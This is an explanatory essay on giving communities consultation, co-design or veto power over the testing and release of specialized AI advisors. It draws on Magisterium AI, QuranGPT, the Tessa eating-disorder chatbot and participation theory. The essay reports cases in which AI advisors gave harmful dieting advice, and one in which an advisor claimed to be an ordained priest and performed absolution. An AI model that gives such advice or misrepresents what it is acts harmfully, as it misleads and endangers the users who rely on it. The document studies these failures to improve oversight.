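# Community control over the pilot testing of specialized AI advisors

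## What specialized AI advisors are and how they are tested before release

A specialized AI advisor is an AI system built or adapted to give advice in one field or from within one tradition. Examples include a chatbot that explains Catholic doctrine and an assistant for people with eating disorders. Religious AI advisors have multiplied since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?* lists systems based on the Quran, the Bible, the Bhagavad Gita and the works of Confucius, and one that imitates Martin Luther.

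Users tend to read a specialized AI advisor's answers as the view of a church or a clinical profession rather than of a software firm. Yet the firm usually decides alone how to test the system and when to release it. The people whose tradition or health is at stake could share authority over the design of the tests (co-design) or have the power to stop a release that the firm wants (a veto). Both proposals concern evaluation, which means any structured test of what a system does, including the choice of questions, judges and pass mark.

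### From a general model to an advisor

Nearly every specialized AI advisor starts from a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it converse about almost anything. Developers specialize the model by writing instructions for it, connecting it to a chosen library of documents, or training it further, and many combine these methods.

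Instructions are text that the software sends to the model along with each user's question. They set a role, a tone and some limits ("answer only from the Quran"). Writing them costs little and takes an afternoon, but they add little knowledge. The model's answers about a religious tradition still draw on its general training, which includes text from the internet. The National's *Religious GPT* (2023) describes an experiment in which Stanford researchers gave the model GPT-3 the opening words "Two Muslims walked into a" and it returned a sentence that ended in gunfire. An instruction to be respectful can suppress such output without making the model better informed about Islam.

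Retrieval lets the model draw on a collection of documents when it answers. Usually, software cuts the documents into passages and converts each one into a vector, a long list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest vectors, and gives them to the model with an instruction to answer from them and cite them. Closeness reflects only subject matter, so a decree of a church council and a journal article about it can score equally well unless the developer adds a rule that ranks one above the other.

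Further training changes the model itself by adjusting its internal weights until its output resembles texts or sample answers that the developer supplies from the tradition. The result may sound more native than the other methods' output. But whoever picks the samples also picks a school of thought, and readers can't notice this from the model's answers because they come without citations. Correcting a trained model is also harder than removing a document from a library.

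Magisterium AI, which the company Longbeard launched in July 2023, relies mainly on retrieval. It is named after the Catholic term for the Church's teaching authority. Ang's *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (2025) describes it as a compound system that joins several AI technologies to a database, which grew from 3,600 documents in September 2023 to 26,323 in April 2025. By then some 510,000 people had used the system at least once. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) put the library at 27,000 documents, and Magisterium AI's app-store listing now gives more than 28,000.

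There is a case for building such an advisor. Ang, who teaches at a pontifical university in Rome, put three hard theological questions to Magisterium AI and to general chatbots, and rated Magisterium AI's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The test was small, with only three questions and one judge. On whether a priest who is not a bishop could ever ordain others, ChatGPT flatly called such ordinations invalid, although medieval popes had authorized some and the Church has never declared them void.

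The Post also called the documents the system's only sources, which seems too simple. Magisterium AI's answer on ordination gave a plausible historical explanation, but Ang found that it cited nothing beyond the Code of Canon Law. The rest of the answer presumably came from the underlying model. Readers can use a citation to check one passage, but the sentences around it may not be based on the library at all.

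Other errors came from the library or from the way the system used it. Shortly after launch, a user asked why the Church does not ordain women and received a line attributed to Thomas Aquinas about women's "state of subjection". The quotation was in the source, but a Catholic teacher today would be unlikely to give it as the reason, and the developers later fixed the answer. USCCB's *Catholic chat bot* (2024) reports that in April 2024 the system answered "no" when asked whether a priest may bless people in a same-sex relationship, although recent Vatican guidance had left room for such blessings. A year later, Ang found that the system kept citing *Fiducia Supplicans*, the Vatican's declaration on blessings, even after explicit instructions to leave it out.

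Ang proposes that developers rank documents by recency, authority and form, which means whether an old text's wording still conveys its point. Ang admits that these criteria can conflict. Aquinas, for example, wrote seven centuries ago but outranks most later theologians. Someone has to settle such conflicts, and Catholics disagree even about what belongs in the library. One user wanted only official teaching, without remarks popes made to reporters during flights, while Ang wants more philosophy, theology and history. Zagano (2025), in an opinion column, objects to that mixture. When Zagano asked about women deacons, the system drew on two articles from a conservative journal and presented the matter as closed, while in Zagano's view the Church was still discussing it. Engineers cannot fix this kind of error by improving accuracy, because the parties do not agree on the right answer.

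### The path to release

A Scientific American article on how developers give chatbots their values reported few regulations, no agreed method and, until recently, little outside input. But most advisors go through roughly the same steps, and when the developer alone is in charge, the same few people make the decisions at each step.

The founder or management decides what the advisor is for, including whom it serves and which questions it should refuse, but users may want it for something else. Fardeem Munir built HadithGPT, based on the recorded sayings and deeds of Muhammad, as a source of inspiration. People asked it detailed questions about Islamic law, which Munir thought no AI could validly answer. According to The National, he shut it down and later relaunched it with tighter limits and a notice telling users to consult real scholars.

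Then someone on the team writes or collects test questions, and someone judges the answers. In a small project this can be one person. Ali Zahid Raja, who built a chatbot called Islam & AI in Pakistan, asked friends to try controversial questions, then read the results and fixed what looked wrong. The choice of judges matters because a panel of ordinary users could approve an advisor that invents scripture. *Large Language Models (LLMs) are hallucinating in Arabic about the Quran* (2025) observes that experts in Classical Arabic, and people who know the Quran by heart, can spot the errors when ChatGPT misquotes a verse, but less educated readers struggle to.

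The developer also sets the pass mark, if there is one, by deciding what share of answers must be good and which single errors should block release. If the only requirement is 95 good answers out of 100, an advisor with 98 good answers passes even if one of the two bad ones tells a person with anorexia to eat less.

The developer then runs a pilot, a limited trial with real users before general release. The developer chooses the users, how long the trial lasts and which problems would end it. In practice, a pilot can be hard to distinguish from a release. In April 2024, Longbeard's founder, Matthew Sanders, described Magisterium AI as still in beta, when people in 150 countries were using it.

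Management decides whether to release the system. A stricter arrangement would add a release gate, a point at which a named body must approve the system before it moves on, but a developer acting alone has no such body unless it creates one. Updates continue for as long as the system runs and can include new documents, new instructions, or a newer underlying model. Any of these can change the system's answers, and the old test results then no longer apply to the version in use. Engineers or a contractor often decide whether to update.

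Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, argue that evaluation should begin earlier and involve more people, including those who stand to gain or lose from the choice of criteria. Evaluators would turn these people's concerns into defined things to measure, and the results would inform decisions about whether to start a pilot, expand it or retire the system. Holmes et al. note that developers have mostly used co-design and similar methods to shape the system itself and seldom its evaluation.

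### Three releases without community control

Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, did the most harm or came closest to it. A research team built it with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit advocacy group. The version the team tested was rule-based, so it could only return replies that people had written in advance. *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (Michigan Public, 2023) quotes the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team, as saying, "By design it, it couldn't go off the rails." In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a feature that generated new answers. Cass's founder says NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive says nobody told the association about it and that the association would have refused.

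In late May 2023, as NEDA was closing its human helpline, Sharon Maxwell tried its chatbot, Tessa. Maxwell was a consultant on eating disorders who had lived with one for years, starting in childhood. Tessa recommended losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell pointed out that this advice might sound harmless to a general listener. A judge without her history could easily have marked it as sound. NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots, and said the chatbot "may have given information that was harmful" (Fortune, 2023). Fortune reported that Tessa had been due to take over from the helpline's staff on June 1, though NEDA later said that people had conflated two separate decisions.

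The untested update was probably not the only problem. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder organization, had already complained that Tessa was steering users from "unhealthy" snacks to fruit. Cass says that this was part of the prewritten text, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that the team wrote it. Somebody quickly removed the passage, but the complaint did not lead to a review of the whole system, or at least not to one that caught what Maxwell found seven months later. Ostroff and Maxwell both had close experience of eating disorders, but neither had a formal role in testing.

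Catholic Answers, a lay organization in San Diego that explains and defends the Catholic faith, tested its advisor more than most. On April 23, 2024, it launched "Father Justin", an animated priest who answered questions from the group's own library. In The Pillar's *I just have to take my lumps*, chief operating officer Jon Sorensen said the group had run six months of trials with "thousands of people" before the launch. The head of information technology, Chris Costello, described four or five months of development in all, so the exact length of the trials is uncertain. Christian (2024) reports in *Catholic Answers ‘no less resolved’ to use AI after ‘Father Justin’ brouhaha* that the team also entered questions from real callers to its radio show, and that Costello found the answers different from the hosts' but accurate.

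Those questions did not cover most of the problems. The character claimed to be an ordained priest, and when The Pillar's reporter asked for confession, it performed the whole rite and pronounced absolution, which in Catholic teaching only a real priest can give. It also approved baptizing a baby with Gatorade in an emergency. Other users posted similar screenshots, and Catholic Answers withdrew the priest character within about a day. The organization had said in its launch announcement that it was confident users would not mistake the AI for a human being, which may well have been true. But many critics objected to the use of a priest character at all, and a test of factual accuracy could not have revealed that objection.

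The Father Justin case counts against the view that more testers are the answer. Sorensen admitted that the public found holes that months of trials had missed, and concluded that only public use finds them. It is at least as plausible that the fault lay in how the trials were set up. Sorensen did not say who the thousands of testers were or what they had to judge, and nothing suggests that any of them could have stopped the launch. Costello said the team "knew" that the app would be controversial, but they released the priest character anyway.

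QuranGPT was released with less preparation, as far as has been reported. Raihan Khan, a 20-year-old student in Kolkata, combined the Quran with the model GPT-3.5 Turbo and announced the chatbot at the start of Ramadan in March 2023. The National reported 60,000 searches from 73 countries in the first 36 hours. Khan had tried to keep the chatbot from commenting on other religions or on anything outside the Quran, but neither The National nor Scientific American describes a test before launch. The next morning, Khan found that the traffic had crashed the service and that some of the comments were threats.

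Nobody has documented a harmful answer from QuranGPT. Khan normally could not see users' prompts, but a few became visible during a software update later that year, including "Can I beat my wife?" The reply had urged discussion and nonviolence. Khan was understandably pleased with it, but it is worrying that Khan saw it only by accident, because a harmful reply could just as easily have gone unnoticed. Scientific American mentions documented cases in which Gita GPT, a Hindu counterpart, condoned killing in defence of one's duty.

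"Whoever owns a system decides what it will and won't say," Longbeard's founder, Sanders, says in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization* (Shiner, 2026), an interview for Crux, a Catholic news site that Longbeard has long sponsored. Sanders was talking about the Church's dependence on technology firms, but the remark also applies to Longbeard, since the Vatican has not formally approved Magisterium AI, according to Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT*. Sanders now wants the Vatican's commission on AI to help establish an authoritative Catholic benchmark. The Church, or some part of it, would then choose the questions and right answers instead of the developer, but a firm whose product scored badly could still release it.

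## Consultation, co-design and veto as different powers

A developer could describe both a Vatican benchmark and a Vatican right to block releases as "community involvement", but that term doesn't specify what happens when the developer and the community disagree. In a consultation, the developer asks for the community's views and then decides alone. In co-design, either side can make proposals, but both must agree on the decision. A community with a veto can stop a step but can't choose what happens instead.

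Constitutional theory has long separated the power to shape a decision from the power to block it. In *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, a book of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu distinguished the power of resolving, which is the power to make rules or amend other people's, from the power of rejecting, which is only the power to annul them. He thought the power to approve a rule added nothing to the power to reject it, because approval only announces that one won't reject the rule. By that reasoning, any body that must approve an AI advisor before its release holds a veto, even if its role is officially called something else. Co-design gives a community a share in the power of resolving. A community with only a veto can keep rejecting poor lists of test questions but can't add a question of its own.

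### Arnstein's ladder and its use in AI

Most schemes for grading participation go back to *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal program for poor urban neighborhoods. The ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials try to educate or "cure" people. Informing, consultation and placation come next, and Arnstein calls these three tokenism because officials keep the right to decide. Citizens hold real power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

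Arnstein objected that nobody has to act on what people say in a consultation. Surveys can also mislead when respondents don't know their options. Poor mothers kept asking for playgrounds, but most of them didn't know they could have asked for other things, such as free health insurance. A developer who asks believers which of two chatbot answers they prefer could be misled in the same way if nobody tells them that the chatbot could decline to answer. Still, consultation sometimes changes a plan. Planners in Denver assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. Residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed checks, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead, though the residents had no power to insist on this.

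Vetoes appear at several places on Arnstein's ladder rather than on a rung of their own. In Philadelphia, which Arnstein classed as a partnership, a residents' council held five of eleven seats on the policy committee, and no plan could go to the city council until officials had settled any differences with the residents. In New Haven, which Arnstein put one rung higher, under delegated power, a neighborhood corporation could write the entire plan and held eleven of 21 seats on the board that reviewed it. Yet in both cities the elected city council could reject the finished plan, because federal rules required its approval. New Haven's residents therefore controlled most of the design, but the final say belonged to a council with little control over it. Richmond, California, agreed to give citizens a counter-veto against its council, but the terms were ambiguous and nobody had tested them.

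*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) classifies participation with a grid. The columns are four modes of participation, in which developers consult people, include them, collaborate with them or let them own the process. The rows cover why participation is needed, what is open to participants' input, who takes part and in what form. A project can be consultative in one row and collaborative in another, which a single ladder of participation cannot show.

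Delgado and colleagues applied the grid to 80 research papers on participatory AI. All 80 projects let people influence the user interface, but only eight gave them input into the model itself, and only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose. Project leads picked the participants in 74 projects. No project let participants rule out AI altogether, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, since a project whose community had rejected AI would probably never have become a paper on AI design.

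Delgado and colleagues describe co-design in the technology literature as creative cooperation, typically without an explicit concern with power. A firm can therefore honestly advertise co-design after holding a few workshops, but the workshops were consultation if the firm was free to ignore their results.

### Which power over which decision

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) grades power separately for each kind of decision. A public process may only inform the developer, it may produce rules that take effect unless the developer vetoes them, or it may bind the developer outright. The developer holds the veto in the second arrangement, so any mention of a veto needs to specify whose it is. At a higher level, a binding process starts automatically when an agreed condition is met. A community needs a similar trigger, because it cannot refuse a release if nobody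 has to ask it. The paper notes that one company could share power over releases at one level and over its model's rules at another.

The table applies consultation, co-design and veto to nine decisions about a specialized AI advisor.

| Decision | Consultation | Co-design | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Members comment on the developer's plan | Both sides settle whom the advisor serves and what it should refuse | Members can stop the project before work starts |
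| Data | Members suggest texts | Both sides choose and rank the texts | Members can keep a text out |
| Test questions | Members send in questions and the developer picks | Both sides write and approve the list | Members can reject the list |
| Judges | Members suggest names | Both sides appoint the panel | Members can turn down a judge |
| Pass mark | Members describe the errors they fear | Both sides set the score and the errors that fail a system outright | Members can reject a mark as too low |
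| Start of the pilot | Members comment on the test results | Both sides choose the users, the length and the stopping rules | No user gets access while members object |
| Release | Members comment on the pilot | Both sides decide together and may attach conditions | The system stays unreleased while members object |
| Updates | Members hear of a change and comment | Both sides decide which changes need a new test | The old version stays in use while members object |
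| Withdrawal | Members complain and the developer decides | Both sides agree in advance what triggers a shutdown | Members can only keep the system running |

The last cell reflects the fact that a veto blocks a step. Withdrawing a system is a step, so vetoing it would keep the system online. To have a running system switched off, a community needs the power to order the shutdown. Alternatively, it can give permission for a limited time, such as a year, so that keeping the system online after that requires new permission, which the community can refuse.

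The row on updates matters because a veto over only Tessa's first release would not have covered Cass's later change. However, a veto over updates can also block a repair.

Researchers have started to try co-design in testing. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) describes work with three communities on rubrics, the scoring guides that judges use. Experts or compliance teams usually choose the criteria for measuring fairness, but in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), people without AI training turned their own ideas of fairness into measurable criteria, with help from researchers and a software prototype.

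### A veto over the test and a veto over the release

Mining law in Australia's Northern Territory separates these two vetoes. A company first explores the land to test what lies under it, and later asks to mine there. Traditional owners of Aboriginal land can refuse exploration, but once they have agreed to it they cannot block mining, according to *The Aboriginal Land Rights Act*, a guide from the Central Land Council, an elected Aboriginal body. The company must still reach a further agreement with the land council before it mines.

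The owners' veto is still strong, because a company that cannot explore is unlikely to mine. Its main drawback is that they must use it before anyone knows what is in the ground. A community that could refuse an AI pilot but not the release after it would have the same problem, because it would have to decide before the pilot produced any evidence.

A community veto over AI testing would also have a problem that the landowners don't face, because software developers can skip the trial, as QuranGPT's apparently did. If a community blocks a test and no rule forbids releasing an untested system, the developer can release it anyway, leaving the community worse off than if it had agreed to the test. So a veto over testing only protects people if developers can't release a system without the test.

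A community can also hold a veto over release but not over testing. It then has no say in the test questions, the judges or the pass mark, but the developer needs its agreement before the public can use the system.

### Absolute, delaying and conditional vetoes

Nobody can override an absolute veto, such as the one each permanent member of the UN Security Council has over most resolutions. A delaying veto only postpones a decision. Under the French constitution of 1791, the legislature could overcome the king's refusal by passing the same law again in two successive sessions, which would have taken four to six years. In software, even a six-month delay can matter a great deal, but it hurts developers unequally. A student's project may not survive it, while a large firm can wait.

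A conditional veto either lets the holder refuse only on certain grounds or lets someone else override the refusal on certain grounds. The Northern Territory's land rights law is of the second type (Australian Government, 2023). An exploration license needs the land council's consent unless the Governor-General proclaims that the national interest requires the license. Even then, the company and the council must try to agree on terms. If they fail, either can ask for a government-appointed commissioner to settle them, and the council must accept the result if the company does. After an override, the council therefore can no longer refuse but still has some say over the conditions.

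How much power a community has through a veto that can be overridden depends on the grounds for overriding it. According to the Central Land Council, Justice Woodward, whose inquiry led to the law, wanted the government to override a refusal only as "a matter of necessity". If an AI developer could override a refusal for "business reasons", the community would in practice only be consulted.

The rule for what happens when a community gives no answer matters nearly as much. If a land council makes no decision within the negotiating period, usually about two years, the application lapses. The company can then apply again, and the minister sets a new period of at most 12 months. A refusal protects the land better because it normally blocks the company from reapplying for five years. An AI developer might prefer the opposite rule, under which a release goes ahead unless the community objects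 within 30 days, but that would be hard on a community body run by volunteers.

One law can also give different groups different powers. Under the Australian Government's text, the traditional owners must consent as a group to the terms of a license, while other Aboriginal communities that it may affect need only be given an adequate chance to express their views. Central Land Council's *Making mining agreements* explains that another Australian law, the Native Title Act, gives title holders a right to negotiate with developers but no veto over exploration. This right is stronger than consultation because the company has to bargain. Free, prior and informed consent means agreement sought from an Indigenous people before a step is taken, and many governments have been reluctant to treat it as a veto.

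Vetoes also differ in how much they block. With a partial veto, Catholics who objected to Father Justin could have rejected the priest character and let the question-answering app go ahead. If they could veto only the whole product, they would have had to either accept the character or block the app.

A duty to give reasons is separate from these powers and can apply to either side. If a developer must explain why it ignored advice, ignoring it becomes more awkward, but the developer still decides. A body that must explain its refusal still has a veto. Under the Vatican's code of canon law, a censor gives a written opinion on a book that needs Church permission, and a bishop who refuses permission must tell the author why. The author can then revise the book. The same duty might be harder on a community whose objection concerns knowledge it doesn't want to disclose.

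### When several bodies each hold a veto

An advisor may need approval from more than one community. Suppose, for illustration, that one body wrongly refuses a good system 10% of the time and catches a harmful one 60% of the time. If five such bodies each have a veto and judge independently, a good system gets through only if all five accept it. This happens with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so wrong refusals rise to 41%. A harmful system gets through only if all five miss it, which happens with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so together they catch 99%.

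Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad the two errors are. Suppose 20 out of 100 systems are harmful. One body would refuse eight good systems and let eight harmful ones through, while five bodies would refuse about 33 good systems and let almost no harmful ones through. Using five bodies therefore stops roughly eight more harmful systems but refuses 25 more good ones, which is worthwhile only if releasing a harmful system does more than about three times as much damage as refusing a good one. It probably does for an advisor on eating disorders, but probably not for one that explains the church calendar.

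In practice, bodies are seldom independent. If they read the same test report or belong to the same networks, both figures move closer to those for a single body.

| Arrangement | Good systems refused | Harmful systems caught |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 10% | 60% |
| Five independent bodies, each with a veto | 41% | 99% |
| Five bodies that share one judgment half the time and otherwise judge independently | 25% | 79% |
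| Five bodies that always agree | 10% | 60% |
| Five independent bodies, with two refusals needed to stop a release | 8% | 91% |

The correlation between the bodies' decisions can differ for good and harmful systems. If the bodies agree on what is acceptable but each knows about different dangers, they can wrongly refuse only about 10% of good systems while catching nearly 100% of harmful ones. If five bodies share a blind spot but have separate objections to good systems, they could refuse 41% of good systems and still catch only 60% of harmful ones. Giving all five the same summary from the developer can easily create that blind spot.

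In this example, requiring two refusals does better than a single body on both counts, but it abolishes the individual vetoes. That is fine if the five bodies are judging the same thing and making different mistakes. It is a poor rule if each body speaks for different people, because a harm to one group may be visible only to that group, and that group's refusal alone would not block the system. The arithmetic also assumes that everyone could eventually agree on which systems were harmful. On a question like women deacons, the bodies would disagree about which refusals were mistakes.

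### Two hard cases

A community might write the test questions but be unable to see the results. The closest documented case is Kenya's part in a 2025 joint exercise by government AI safety institutes, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines. Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models itself. Other institutions set the harm categories and the scoring. Adan and colleagues call Kenya's share "content authority", as distinct from "framework authority" over the rules of the evaluation.

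Kenya was better off than the community in the hard case because its staff contributed to the analysis and co-wrote the report. This access matters because people who know the language are best placed to notice some scoring errors. In this exercise, automated judging was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, the language Kenya had worked on. A community that never saw the scores could not find such a fault. It would have co-designed the questions but had no share in the judging or the pass mark. It would not even be properly consulted on release, because it could not comment on results it had never seen.

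A community that can refuse release but had no part in the test has a full veto and no co-design. It must decide on evidence that other people chose to collect, but if it may refuse for any reason, it can reject that evidence as inadequate and hold out for a better test. Community leaders in Philadelphia did something similar when the city asked them to endorse an application of more than 400 pages that they had not helped to write. They threatened a protest, won a couple of weeks to review it, and wrote their own section on citizen participation, which the city submitted word for word. Arnstein found that residents had gained a significant share of power in about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities, and that in all but one of those, angry residents had forced the city to negotiate.

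A community loses this leverage if it may refuse only systems that fail the test, because the developer can then control the veto by writing a test that its system will pass.

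## Which communities have a claim, and who may speak for them

Before a community can use a veto, someone has to decide who belongs to it and who may refuse on its behalf. NEDA, the psychologists who built Tessa, and people with eating disorders could each have claimed to be the community concerned, and they would probably have asked for different tests.

### Three grounds for a claim

Three kinds of community can have a claim. A source community is one whose texts, speech or knowledge the developer used to build the advisor. A represented community is one whose tradition or interests the developer presents the advisor as speaking for. An affected community consists of people whose lives the advice may change, whether or not they use the advisor.

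These grounds justify a say in different parts of an evaluation. Someone whose recorded speech was used to build a language tool has a reason to control how the developer uses the recordings, but no obvious right to decide how many errors other people should tolerate. When an advisor represents a tradition, the tradition's members have a claim over what counts as a right answer. The people who bear the consequences of bad advice have the best claim over the pass mark, and especially over which errors should each be enough on its own to block a release.

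Being a source counts for less in old traditions, because many of the sources are dead and can't be consulted. This is true of much of Magisterium AI's source community, including Aquinas. If the Church claims to be that community's heir, the claim is hard to tell apart from its claim to be represented. Being a source matters most when the material is recent and the developer can find the people who supplied it, as with recordings of a minority language. The internet text behind a general model gives the weakest claim of this kind, because millions of people wrote it and nobody can list them.

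### The all-affected principle

An affected community's claim comes from the all-affected principle in democratic theory, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. A group can't choose its first voters by vote, because it would already need voters to do so. The political philosopher Robert Goodin suggests that the usual criteria for choosing them, such as shared territory or nationality, are only rough stand-ins for shared interests, since people who live near each other tend to affect each other (*Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, 2007). If so, the underlying rule is to include whoever is affected.

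But nobody can apply this rule before the decision, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who is in it. For example, if the designers of an AI advisor for landlords let it recommend strict screening, the advice will mostly hurt applicants with poor credit. If they let it recommend steep rent increases, it will mostly hurt sitting tenants. A panel of sitting tenants might fight the rent increases and accept the screening, and then the applicants hurt by it would have had no vote.

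Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision could affect. He accepted that this would give nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything, so he also considered fallbacks such as limiting what a group may decide or compensating the outsiders it harms. A release decision is easier than the general case because the main options are known in advance (release the advisor, hold it back or change it first) and a pilot gives some evidence of whom the advice reaches. A developer can start with a rough list of affected groups and add to it during the pilot, but whoever draws up the first list has a good deal of power.

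Having a say is also much less than having a veto. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, explains why everyone affected can't have a veto. Suppose that going for a drive very slightly endangers a pedestrian, while staying at home very slightly raises the chance that the floor will collapse on the neighbor below. The driver has to do one or the other, so the pedestrian and the neighbor can't both have the right to forbid the option that endangers them. An eating-disorder chatbot poses the same problem, because a wrong answer could harm some users and refusing to answer could harm others.

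Steel finds it more plausible that a community could give permission as a whole. But Steel argues that a community in a democracy already does this through its laws, and that researchers who follow those laws have the permission they need. Tenants are fairly well placed in this respect, since they can vote and housing law gives them some protection.

The argument works less well for a religious chatbot. Few laws cover such systems, and a legislature that has never considered them has not obviously approved them. A state also speaks for all its citizens, most of whom may not belong to the tradition in question.

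### Former believers, language learners and tenants

A religious advisor doesn't represent people who have left the religion, but it can still affect them. A parent might ask it how to treat a daughter who has stopped believing, and the answer could influence whether the family keeps speaking to her. That gives the daughter a claim over such questions, though not over what the religion teaches about the afterlife. Current members may object that people who left are hostile. Some are, but their hostility matters more when they judge answers than when they write test questions, since a hostile question can still be realistic.

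A tool that teaches the Māori language would have many users who aren't Māori. These learners can say whether the lessons are clear, but they don't know the language well enough to tell whether the tool's Māori is correct. They also have less to lose. If thousands of them pick up the same mistake, each has learned one thing wrong, but Māori have to live with the change to their language. A Māori person who never learned the language has a good reason to have a say in the tool's purpose and in who profits from it, because the tool represents their people, but a fluent speaker still has to check the grammar.

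The landlord advisor could lead to tenants losing their homes, even though they didn't write its texts and it doesn't represent them. Research ethics has tended to overlook people in this position. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) gives guidance for trials that randomly assign whole groups, such as schools or villages, to treatments. It counts people as research participants if a trial targets them directly or if researchers collect data from them or identifiable private data about them. Patients don't count if a trial only trains their doctors, because the doctors must still act in their patients' interests. Landlords have no such duty to tenants, so this reason for excluding patients doesn't apply to tenants.

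*Gaps in the Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct* (Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues, 2025) lists "research bystanders" among the matters the guidance should address. Its example is a dengue trial that releases mosquitoes. People who live nearby have to put up with the insects, but no rule protects them unless researchers also test their blood or otherwise study them.

Tenants should therefore have a strong role in writing the tests. A veto is harder to justify, because landlords and tenants are often in dispute, and tenants could use a veto to keep landlords from getting accurate legal advice.

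### Matching protections to communities

A community may have a claim but no one to exercise it. In *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research*, Weijer and Emanuel (2000) proposed a way to work out what researchers owe to different communities. They sort communities into types by the characteristics that matter for research, identify which characteristics each possible protection requires, and give each type the protections that suit it. Some communities warrant both consent and consultation, some only consultation, and some no added protection.

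Tindana, Singh and colleagues (2007), in *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, reproduce the characteristics, of which there are ten:

- a common culture, with its own traditions, body of knowledge and history
- a culture that covers much of its members' lives
- shared customs concerning health
- a legitimate political authority
- a representative group or individuals
- a way to set priorities in health care
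- a common location
- a common economy or shared resources
- a communication network
- members who see themselves as a community

A community can consent only if a person or body can make binding decisions for its members. Weijer and Emanuel give a legislative assembly, a mayor and a tribal council as examples. Consultation requires less. According to *Beginning community engagement at a busy biomedical research programme*, an account of a research program in Kilifi, Kenya, it needs representatives who give a fair and accurate picture of the community.

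For an AI advisor, shared customs concerning health would give way to shared beliefs or practices in the advisor's field. The matching step might then look like this:

| Power over a pilot | What the community needs to use it |
|---|---|
| Refuse the pilot or the release | An authority that members accept and whose powers cover the matter |
| Co-design the questions and pass mark | Representatives whom members accept, and some shared knowledge or values to test against |
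| Keep a text or recording out | A known owner or custodian of the material |
| Comment on the plan and the results | A way to reach members and hear back from them |

The method gives power to communities organized enough to use it, and these aren't necessarily the ones in most danger. People with anorexia, for example, have no legislature, but bad advice could kill them. If a developer reads "no added protection" as "no protection needed", the method will fail the people who most need protection. They can still have other safeguards, such as clinical review and a strict pass mark, that don't require anyone to have authority to speak for them.

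### What a gatekeeper can and can't agree to

Medical researchers have often gone ahead without checking who had the authority to speak for a group. When a trial assigns whole villages or schools to treatments, asking each person first can be impractical, so researchers turn to a gatekeeper, a person or body that gives or refuses permission on the group's behalf. In *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials*, Gallo, Weijer and colleagues (2012) examined a random sample of 300 such published trials and found that only 69 (23%) clearly identified a gatekeeper.

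Most of the trials that didn't report a gatekeeper probably had one. When the team surveyed the trials' authors, 95% of the 181 who replied said their trial had one. That is about 172 trials, or 57% of the total even if none of the remaining trials had a gatekeeper. Readers of most of the published papers couldn't have found out who had agreed on the group's behalf or whether that person had any right to.

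The gatekeepers Gallo and colleagues found included coaches, managers, mayors, fire chiefs and school principals. In a Canadian trial of a school exercise program, principals enrolled their schools and teachers accepted the program on behalf of their pupils, regardless of whether parents had agreed to have their children evaluated. In Belgium, a principal cited "lack of time" when turning down a trial of a computer program on dietary fat. That is a fair reason for a school to refuse, but it has little to do with what was good for the pupils.

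Gallo and colleagues conclude that gatekeepers generally can't consent for individuals. Proxy consent is meant for people who can't decide for themselves, and it normally comes from a relative who knows their wishes. Most members of a village or a workplace can decide for themselves, have never authorized anyone else to do so, and may hardly know the gatekeeper.

The Ottawa Statement turned this into rules. Under recommendation 8, gatekeepers should not give proxy consent for individuals in their group. Under recommendation 9, researchers should get a gatekeeper's permission to enroll a group if the trial may substantially affect the group's interests and the gatekeeper has legitimate authority to decide for it. This permission doesn't replace the consent of individual participants. Weijer and colleagues hold that a legitimate gatekeeper's office must carry the power to make such decisions,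 and that the group's members must recognize that power. If members don't clearly accept it for the particular decision, the gatekeeper's authority is questionable.

Applied to an AI pilot, the rules would let a bishop keep an advisor out of the diocese's parishes, but not enroll parishioners without each person's consent.

The rules are less clear about refusals. Goldstein and colleagues reviewed 53 publications that discussed the Ottawa Statement and found 24 gaps in it, including when a gatekeeper may justifiably withhold permission. According to some of those publications, health administrators may block a study because it could expose weaknesses in their own services. A diocese could have a similar conflict of interest over an advisor that answers questions about abuse by clergy. A revision of the Ottawa Statement is under way, but it was still forthcoming in January 2026 (Goldstein,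 Shaw and colleagues, 2026) and doesn't seem to have appeared since.

Weijer contributed to the 2000 method, the gatekeeper study, the Ottawa Statement and the review of its gaps, so the agreement among these four is weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached the same view.

### Juengst's case against group permission

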